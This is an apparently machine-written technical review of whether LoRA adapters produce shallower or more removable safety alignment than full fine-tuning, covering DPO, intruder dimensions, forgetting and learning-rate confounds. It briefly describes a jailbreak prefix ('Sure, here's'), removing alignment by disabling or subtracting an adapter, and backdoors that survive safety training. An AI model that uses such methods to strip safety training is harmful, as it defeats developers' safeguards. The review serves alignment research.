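# Does low-rank adaptation produce shallower and more removable alignment?

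## Adapters, preference training and what shallow alignment means

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and behave in other ways they want. Most of what people call alignment happens in this later training.

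Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Another option is to leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra numbers beside them, called an adapter. The usual way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for efficient fine-tuning. Alignment researchers often have no alternative. For *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) wanted some full fine-tuning runs for comparison but could not fit them in memory. If alignment trained with adapters covered less or were easier to remove, many models would be less safe than they look, and many experiments would not reliably predict how fully fine-tuned models behave.

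### Weight matrices and low-rank adapters

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, often 4,096 of them in a model with seven or eight billion weights. Multiplying that list by a weight matrix gives a new list, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 blocks in sequence, each with six weight matrices. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and two are in the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

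During fine-tuning, a training program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures its error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Together, these adjustments change a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. Full fine-tuning puts no restriction on ΔW, but Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb that it needs 16 GB of memory per billion weights, or about 128 GB for a model with eight billion.

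Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and building the update from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is the rank. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands those to m numbers. The adapter can therefore only add a combination of the same r directions to W's output, whatever the input. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

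The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts. Dividing it by r reduces the need to retune the other settings when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues found that with Adam, the usual optimiser, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. People choose quite different values. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), a study of models with seven billion weights, used rank 64 with α = 16 for one kind of training and rank 16 with α = 32 for another. The multiplier α/r is 0.25 in the first case and 2 in the second.

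A rank-r adapter on an m by n matrix has (m + n)r trainable parameters. The counts below are for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 weights.

| Rank r | Numbers to train | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 2,048, LoRA no longer saves any parameters, and the update still reaches only half of the 4,096 possible directions. The saving comes from keeping r small. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each block, which cut the file they had to store for each fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB.

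An adapter can stay in its own file, or its owner can merge it into W. A merged model has the same shape and speed as the original. Anyone who has A and B can reverse the merge by subtracting their scaled product, which Hu and colleagues presented as a convenient way to switch between tasks. This looks more like a weakness when the adapter contains the alignment training, because the same subtraction removes that training.

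### Supervised and preference training

LoRA limits which weight updates are possible, and the training objective determines which of those the optimizer searches for. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning work with any of the objectives below.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. The loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it, so training makes the example answers more likely. In refusal SFT, the prompts are harmful requests and the example answers decline them. The training data contains no bad answers marked as bad.

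Preference training supplies that contrast. Its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three stages. Developers begin with SFT. Next they have the model write pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. This penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' probability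 distributions are. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the best possible model for the final RLHF stage is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this says that an answer's reward equals β times the log of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the reference does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains is a loss that a program can compute directly from preference pairs:

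L = −E[ log σ( β log( πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. πθ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, and πref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how close the model stays to the reference (a smaller β allows more drift), and E is the average over all pairs in the data.

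Before training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 15. The gap is then 20, β times the gap is 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss would be just as low if the log-probabilities of both answers had fallen, the preferred one's by 5 and the rejected one's by 25. In practice, DPO works mostly by making rejected answers less likely, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used implementation.

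Computing the loss requires probabilities from two models. With full fine-tuning, that means holding a second complete copy in memory or computing the reference probabilities in advance. With LoRA, the unchanged frozen weights can serve as the reference, so the program switches the adapter off, computes the reference probabilities, and switches it on again. PyTorch provides a function for this, *disable_adapter*, with DPO as the example use. This works only when the frozen weights are the intended reference. In Plaut's two-stage runs, the model from the first round of DPO was the reference for the second, so the frozen weights have to include the first round's changes.

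### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

Most tests of safety training count failures to refuse. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as a change to the harmful prompt, such as adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or to the model's settings. A judge then marks each response as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, another language model or a program that searches for set phrases. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes, so lower is safer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use that term only for tests with an attack and call the rate for plain harmful requests the harmfulness rate,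 but many researchers use one name for both.

Attack success rates are often not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and measure those quantities accurately. They liken the usual failure to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. The number of attempts alone can change the rate, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries.

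*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, lists what a report of an attack success rate must specify: which behaviour counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts are allowed, who or what judges the answers, how often the model refuses harmless requests, and the exact model and settings. Refusals of harmless requests are easy to overlook when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, but they need to be reported because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and is useless.

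### Four meanings of "shallow"

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarizes evidence that alignment added after pretraining is shallow. As few as ten adversarial examples can undo it. It acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, depends on a small fraction of the network's neurons, and can operate through a single direction in the model's internal activity. Further training can move the model back towards its pretrained state. These findings concern different properties, so an adapter could do badly on one and well on another.

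Token depth is how many tokens into an answer the trained model still differs from the model it came from. Qi and colleagues measure it using harmful requests paired with prewritten harmful answers. They feed each answer to both models and compute the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions at every position. Alignment is shallow in this sense if the divergence is large at the start of the answer and then fades. They found this pattern in Llama and Gemma chat models, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives it in theory for both SFT and DPO. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a more direct measure: how strongly the aligned model suppresses the actual unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100.

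Location means where in the network the change sits. If refusal depends on one small component, disabling that component should end it. Researchers can test this by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing, deleting it while the model runs, and counting the refusals that remain. *EvalSafetyGap* cites experiments in which deleting or amplifying such a direction changed refusal in the models tested. It also warns, reasonably, that a localised refusal mechanism does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

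Breadth is how far the behaviour carries beyond the situations in the training data. Plaut's experiments test this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. One asks the model to free up disk space, which a careful assistant would do without deleting important files. Another asks it to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be among the least safe responses. Plaut ran four models that had received safety training from their developers, along with fifteen other open models, and all nineteen scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out what they needed to know. Whatever the four models had learned from their developers' training about refusing harmful requests did not carry over to handling legitimate but risky ones safely.

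Persistence is how much of the behaviour remains after later training aimed at something else. Plaut trained the four models on safety with DPO and LoRA, then trained them again on helpfulness alone, and calculated

persistence = [Safety(S, then H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

where S stands for safety training, H for helpfulness training, and the safety scores run from 0 to 3. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.0, safety training alone 2.0, and the two in sequence 1.84, persistence would be 84%. That is the figure Plaut reports as the overall result, for adapters of rank 16, and rank 64 gave much the same. So at least one kind of LoRA-trained safety holds up well under one kind of later training. Helpfulness data is a mild test, though, compared with data chosen to remove the safety training.

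Backdoors show that a behaviour can have very low breadth and still have high persistence. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has learned to show only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. *Beyond Safe Data* cites work in which implanted backdoors survived SFT, RLHF and adversarial training. The paper counts this as evidence that safety training is shallow, which is fair, since the training failed to remove the backdoors.

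### Why adapters might do worse, and why they might not

One reason to suspect that adapters produce shallower alignment is their size. At rank 16, an adapter trains less than 1% as many numbers as the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains. That might be enough to teach a stock refusal but too little to teach the many distinctions between requests that a good refusal policy needs. Another reason is that LoRA can produce intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions that resemble none in the original matrix.

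The frozen base is another reason for doubt, though a weaker one than it sounds. W still contains everything the model learned in pretraining, including how to write the harmful answer, and the adapter has to work around it. But full fine-tuning usually leaves most of W in place too. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared seven released chat models with their base models. In every pair, the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was at least 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

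After DPO with an adapter, switching the adapter off restores the reference model exactly, so anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can remove the alignment without any training. Once the adapter is merged into the model's weights, it can no longer simply be switched off. But full fine-tuning can also be undone by anyone who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights, since they can compute ΔW and subtract it, so adapters may only make removal more convenient.

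But the needed change may itself be low-rank, in which case an adapter gives up very little. This idea is older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a small set of numbers, used a fixed random projection to spread their effect across all of a model's weights, and looked for the smallest set that reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, 207 numbers were enough on a paraphrase recognition task. Larger models tended to need fewer. Hu and colleagues found something similar in GPT-3 when the task was to turn questions into database queries. Adapters of rank 1 scored 73.4% and adapters of rank 64 scored 73.5%.

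Neither task has much to do with safety, and Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work everywhere. Their counterexample was a task in a language absent from the pretraining data, where the model has to learn something new. Much depends on whether alignment also requires learning something new. Pretraining data contains many refusals and apologies, so learning to refuse may mostly mean choosing among things the model can already do. Learning careful judgement over long tasks with tools may be more like learning a new language.

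The high rank of full fine-tuning updates seems to count against the low-rank view, but rank figures can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* reports 2025 measurements in which the DPO updates to Tulu-3 8B averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Altaf shows the problem with such figures in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A count of the directions with at least 1% of the strongest direction's strength put the DPO update at 97% of full rank, but random noise scored 99.6% on the same count. The update differs more from noise when directions are weighted by strength. Its top direction held 5.8% of the total energy (the sum of the squared strengths), against 0.6% for noise. A long tail of weak directions held most of the rest, and a small adapter cannot reproduce that tail.

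The tail's usefulness seems to depend on the training objective. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on mathematics training that kept only the strongest direction of each update. This retained 2.5% of the performance for SFT, 62.25% for DPO and 100% for online reinforcement learning. On those numbers, a low rank should harm preference training less than it harms SFT, although the SFT and DPO runs used different data and none of the runs involved refusals. The shape of an update also doesn't show whether it contains alignment. When Altaf swapped half of the preference labels at random, so that they carried no preference signal, DPO produced an update with the same shape and directions as with the original labels.

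## What each kind of training does to the weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning both change a weight matrix W to W + ΔW, and two models with very different ΔW can score the same on a task. Researchers have compared the direction of these updates (how they line up with what W already did) and their size (how far the weights moved). Most of the evidence comes from models trained on classification, mathematics and code.

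### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input points along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The strengths are the singular values and the directions are the singular vectors. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. By convention the strongest piece comes first. A matrix that triples the first number in a list of two and leaves the second unchanged has singular values 3 and 1, and its singular vectors lie along the two axes.

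A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 4,096 of these pieces. A LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16, while a full fine-tuning update usually has thousands, most of them weak. Adding ΔW can strengthen a direction that W already had, tilt it slightly, or insert a new one. The number of pieces in ΔW doesn't show which of these changes occurred. Finding out requires decomposing W and W + ΔW separately and comparing the results.

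### How to count intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, used this comparison to discover intruder dimensions in models trained with LoRA. They count the intruders in a matrix like this:

1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the k strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix. They mostly used k = 10.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each one with every singular vector of the original matrix. A cosine of 0 means a right angle.
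4. If even the largest of those cosines is below a threshold, such as 0.5, count the vector as an intruder.

Adding up the counts for all the matrices gives the total for the model.

For example, let W be a 4,096 by 4,096 diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are evenly spaced between 1 and 2. Its singular values are those entries, and its singular vectors are the 4,096 coordinate axes. Let u be the vector with 1/64 in every position. Its length is 1, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1, and its cosine with every axis is 1/64. A rank-1 adapter could add 10uuᵀ to W.

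The new matrix's largest singular value is about 11.5, up from 2 in the old matrix. The corresponding singular vector is almost exactly u, with a cosine of 0.9996. Its cosines with the old singular vectors are all between 0.0149 and 0.0164, or about 1/64, so it is an intruder at any sensible threshold. The other nine vectors in the top ten each have a cosine above 0.9 with an old one, so the intruder count for this matrix is one.

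The intruder is a nearly equal mixture of all the old vectors, so it lies within the space they span. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's largest cosine with the old vectors cannot be below 1/64.

Whether an intruder appears also depends on the strength of the added term. If we add 0.1uuᵀ instead of 10uuᵀ, the new top singular vector still has a cosine of about 0.9 with W's original one, and there is no intruder. If we add 1uuᵀ, an intruder appears, even though 1 is only half of W's largest singular value.

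Spreading the update out also prevents an intruder. The usual measure of an update's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and for 10uuᵀ it is 10. Adding 0.156 to every diagonal entry of W is an update of the same size, but it raises every singular value by 0.156 and leaves every singular vector unchanged.

### Intruders in trained models

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text, on six tasks such as spotting duplicate questions and checking facts. They also analysed larger models that other people had trained. These were versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, and versions of LLaMA2-7B that Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) had trained on code or mathematics for *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. All the training was either SFT or continued pretraining (more next-token prediction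 on ordinary text from one field), so the study did not cover preference training.

The LLaMA2-7B models trained with LoRA had intruders at ranks up to 256. At rank 2,048, the model trained on mathematics had none and looked much like the fully fine-tuned one. In RoBERTa, intruders appeared consistently up to rank 16. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had an intruder among their ten strongest singular vectors, even at loose thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues counted intruders among all the singular vectors of the models trained on code, they found similar numbers with LoRA and full fine-tuning. They attribute this to code being so different from the pretraining text.

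In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain why full fine-tuning avoids intruders at the top. They derived a formula that estimates, from the singular values of W, how strong a new direction must be to become an intruder. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the updates were spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, respectively, and the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA has to fit a comparable update into at most r directions, so some of them cross the threshold, as 10uuᵀ did in the example.

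Their formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two of the measured value on 82% of layers. Assigning every layer its adapter's median threshold did just as well (83%), but the median is only available after measuring and can't show which layers are at risk. The formula can show this, and it was fairly good at separating layers with intruders from layers without.

The number of intruders depends heavily on the model. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters on several models with the same recipe. They found intruders in none of the layers in OLMo-2-7B, 8% to 17% of the layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91% of the layers in Mistral-7B.

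The learning rate also has a large effect. When Xie and Alanwar halved it for Mistral, the share of layers past the threshold fell from 91% to 27%, and the model did no worse on the mathematics it was learning. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained RoBERTa with rank 8 at several learning rates. Higher rates produced more intruder dimensions but similar accuracy after five passes through the data.

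The scaling constant α matters most at high rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 2r, which keeps the multiplier α/r at 2, with a fixed α of 8, which shrinks the multiplier as the rank grows. With α fixed at 8, adapters produced intruders at all ranks, even very high ones. Effective rank estimates how many directions carry most of the update, and it was below 100 for an adapter of rank 768, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning. A high-rank adapter can therefore concentrate its update in far fewer directions than its rank allows.

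### Why LoRA forgets less once and more over several tasks

The standard claim about LoRA is that it learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less, meaning that the model keeps more of the abilities it had before fine-tuning. The claim comes from Biderman and colleagues, who trained LLaMA2-7B with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and the best adapter model solved 22.4%. On three tests of common sense and school science, used to measure forgetting, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the adapter model 61.7%.

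The gap in learning was smaller on data like that used in alignment training. On instructions paired with answers, low-rank adaptation at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code and nearly matched it on mathematics. On a general mixture of conversations and tasks, even lower ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality.

Biderman and colleagues suspected that rank explained the remaining gap, because the full updates had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. But they measured this only for continued pretraining, and they noted that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of singular values, which makes the high rank hard to interpret. Altaf later described this problem more precisely using a comparison with noise.

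Shuttleworth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models that had reached about the same accuracy on their tasks, and the LoRA models usually still forgot less than the fully fine-tuned ones. This suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. But the intruder dimensions in the LoRA models did contribute to forgetting. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, those with more intruder dimensions almost always forgot more (a rank correlation of 0.97), and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

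Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause the forgetting by multiplying the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a number below 1 and leaving the rest of the matrix unchanged. The table gives the results for LLaMA2-7B. Accuracy is the percentage change in the score on the trained task, and forgetting is the percentage change in how much fine-tuning had worsened the model's prediction of ordinary text.

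| Training data | Rank | Accuracy, intruder × 0.7 | Forgetting, intruder × 0.7 | Accuracy, intruder × 0.3 | Forgetting, intruder × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics | 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code | 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
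| Code | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

A mild reduction of the intruders cut forgetting in every row, with little loss of performance on the trained task. In RoBERTa, applying the same reduction to an original singular vector of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence that a model can perform the trained task without them, since the rank-16 mathematics model lost 15% of its accuracy under the stronger reduction.

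Full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than an adapter after one round, even though intruders cause forgetting and full fine-tuning produces almost none. Its forgetting must have another cause, presumably many small changes spread over the whole matrix. An adapter can't make most of those changes, so after a single round it seems to avoid more forgetting than its few intruders cause.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next, and kept testing the model on the earlier tasks. LoRA forgot those tasks faster than full fine-tuning did at every rank, and the lowest ranks forgot fastest. Each round of LoRA added intruders to the ones already merged, while full fine-tuning kept the original singular vectors largely intact. The buildup of intruders is a plausible cause of the faster forgetting, but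 the only evidence is that the two trends occurred together, which is weaker evidence than the scaling test.

Even the single-round result depends on how researchers choose the learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2-small and LLaMA2-7B at many learning rates and saved checkpoints along the way. When they kept only the rate at which each method learned best, they reproduced the finding of Biderman and colleagues. When they compared all the checkpoints, full fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. For any LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The LLaMA2-7B runs, on mathematics, showed the same overall pattern.

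So full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. Raising LoRA's learning rate can have the opposite effect. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings, but it forgot most in one of the other three, after the selection procedure picked an unusually high learning rate.

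### How far the weights move

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning and divided the size of each update by the size of the original weights. As might be expected, this relative change was smaller with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, by a factor of about seven (6.8 in the attention weights and 7.3 in the feed-forward weights).

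LoRA also left the embedding and output layers unchanged, because Verma put no adapters on them. The embedding layer turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the output layer turns the final list into a probability for each token. People usually don't put adapters on these layers, but they can.

The sevenfold figure does not isolate the effect of LoRA. The LoRA run used a model with 32 billion weights, stored the frozen weights at four-bit precision and trained for 100 steps. The full fine-tuning run used a 14-billion-weight model at higher precision and trained for 200 steps. Verma also compared models of the same size on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with long reasoning switched on. Full fine-tuning cut the 14-billion model's score from 45.8% to 22.2%, while a model of the same size trained with LoRA scored 46.7%. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the embedding and output layers.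 That is possible, but the full run again trained for twice as many steps, and nobody restored those two layers to see whether the score recovered.

In safety training, by contrast, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA made larger updates than full fine-tuning in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model. The two findings are compatible because three settings can change which method makes the larger updates.

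The learning rate is the most obvious confound in comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, and it may explain much of the apparent difference between them. Adam moves each trained parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. Mou and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA, in line with the common advice to give LoRA a rate about ten times as high. Each parameter in the adapter could therefore move about ten times as far per step as a weight in the full run. In *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German, full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at about eight times the learning rate.

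The size of the update also depends on the multiplier α/r. The preference study mentioned earlier used multipliers of 0.25 and 2. With the same A and B, the larger multiplier would give an update eight times as large.

The training objective also affects how long the weights keep changing. In DPO, the gradient from each pair of answers is scaled by 1 − σ(z), where z is β times the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 when z reaches 2. SFT keeps changing the weights until the model gives each token of the example answer a probability near 1. This may partly explain why Mou and colleagues saw much smaller updates from DPO than from refusal SFT, although their full fine-tuning runs also went through the refusal data three times and the preference data only once.

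The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Xie and Alanwar took the Mistral adapter and kept its update only in the layers where the formula predicted intruders, then only in the other layers, with the total size matched. They measured perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as a model predicts worse. Perplexity was 4.9 for the original model, 9,340 with the update in the predicted layers, and 39 with the update in the other layers. They had doubled the adapter's strength for this test, and Mistral was the most fragile of their models. In Qwen and Llama, the damage differed between the two sets of layers by a factor of only about 1.5.

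### What this means for alignment

The intruder counts, forgetting scores and update sizes do not measure safety behaviour. Forgetting scores measure the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the behaviour that fine-tuning added will persist. A safety adapter that causes little forgetting leaves the model good at mathematics and code, but the model may refuse harmful requests reliably or hardly at all.

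The six-task experiment comes closest to testing persistence, since it tracked trained behaviour through later training. It gives some reason to worry that merging a safety adapter and then several more for other purposes could weaken the safety training. But Shuttleworth and colleagues used the same method in every round, so the results have two possible explanations. Behaviour learned through an adapter may be fragile, or training with a later adapter may damage earlier behaviour however it was learned. In the second case, a model whose safety training used full fine-tuning would be just as exposed. Distinguishing the two would require two more arms, one with full fine-tuning followed by LoRA and one with the order reversed. The experiment would also need a larger model, because RoBERTa-base has only about 125 million weights and does not write answers.

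In the rank-256 mathematics model, cutting the strongest intruders to 0.3 of their strength left the trained skill almost unchanged. If refusals behaved the same way, weakening the intruders would mostly restore the model's old abilities and leave the refusals in place. The scaling test therefore gives little support to the idea that an adapter stores alignment in an intruder, where anyone who found it could delete it.

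*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) removed the part of an adapter's safety update that overlapped with the strongest singular vectors of the original weights, and safety scores fell. Scaling up the rest of the update made up for the loss. This suggests that the scores fell because the update had become too weak, rather than because the removed part carried some of the safety behaviour, and that the behaviour does not depend on one particular set of directions.

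Preference training is the largest gap in this evidence, since the intruder counts come almost entirely from SFT and continued pretraining. If DPO usually makes smaller updates, fewer of their directions should cross the threshold that Xie and Alanwar calculate, and a DPO adapter might contain few intruders or none. Anyone with such an adapter and its base model could check this without further training.

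## Learning rate, rank and data in a fair comparison

The learning rate affects how well a model learns its task, how much it forgets and how far its weights move. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning can therefore measure how well the researchers tuned each method. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA's average score on a set of classification tasks rose from 54.22 to 90.75 when only the learning rate changed, from 0.000001 to 0.0005. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company that offers LoRA training, warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning and wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly.

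Many researchers don't search for a good learning rate. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed rate. They then tuned the original LoRA and nine proposed improvements. The best scores of all ten were within 1–2% of each other, although gains of 10% or more had been claimed for some of the improvements.

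### The best rate for each method

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) searched for the best learning rate separately at every rank and for full fine-tuning, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and ranks from 1 to 512. In SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with enough rank learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit to 14 models), though runs of fewer than about 100 steps seemed to need a ratio nearer 15. Because B starts at zero, changes to A have almost no effect on the model until B grows.

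Ten is not a universal constant, though. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a typical ratio of about 33, and an earlier version of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommended 20 to 100. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, help explain why the ratio varies. With the usual starting values, they show that a training step changes a layer's output by an amount that grows in proportion to

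η² × s × r × n

where η is the learning rate, s is the multiplier in front of BA, r is the rank and n is the width of the weight matrix. Keeping the change at a useful size means setting η in proportion to 1/√(srn). If s is constant, quadrupling the rank halves the best rate. If s is α/r, the rank cancels out and one rate suits all ranks, which is roughly what both Chen and colleagues and Thinking Machines observed.

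The best learning rate also depends on the starting values. When Chen and colleagues started with random values in B and zeros in A, and kept the multiplier at 1, the best LoRA rate was close to the best rate for full fine-tuning in most of their models. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that LoRA needs a high learning rate only because people set α too low. So a tenfold ratio is a reasonable place to start a search, but using it doesn't make a comparison fair.

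### Rank, data and adapted layers

A low-rank adapter can also run out of capacity. In Thinking Machines' SFT runs, low-rank adapters at first followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning, then learned more slowly. Lower-rank adapters fell behind sooner. As a rough rule, Thinking Machines recommends at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the example answers.

Most safety datasets are well within a LoRA adapter's capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, enough to store roughly 10 megabytes of data. Ten thousand refusals of 100 tokens each would total only one million tokens. Capacity is therefore unlikely to limit refusal SFT, unless the adapter is very small or the model has to memorise many new facts.

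LoRA's limited capacity does show up in memorisation. *GRAFT* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to find scientific papers from memory. Recall was 0.237 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.322 with full fine-tuning. But the paper used a single learning rate for each method, and LoRA's was only four times that of full fine-tuning, so poor tuning may account for part of the gap.

The choice of layers matters even when an adapter has ample capacity. Many researchers have followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only the attention matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward layers, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not help further. A study that adapts only attention may therefore find a weakness that a better-placed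 adapter would not have.

Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, can also bias the comparison. On one reasoning dataset, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so using small batches avoids the problem.

### Why rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning

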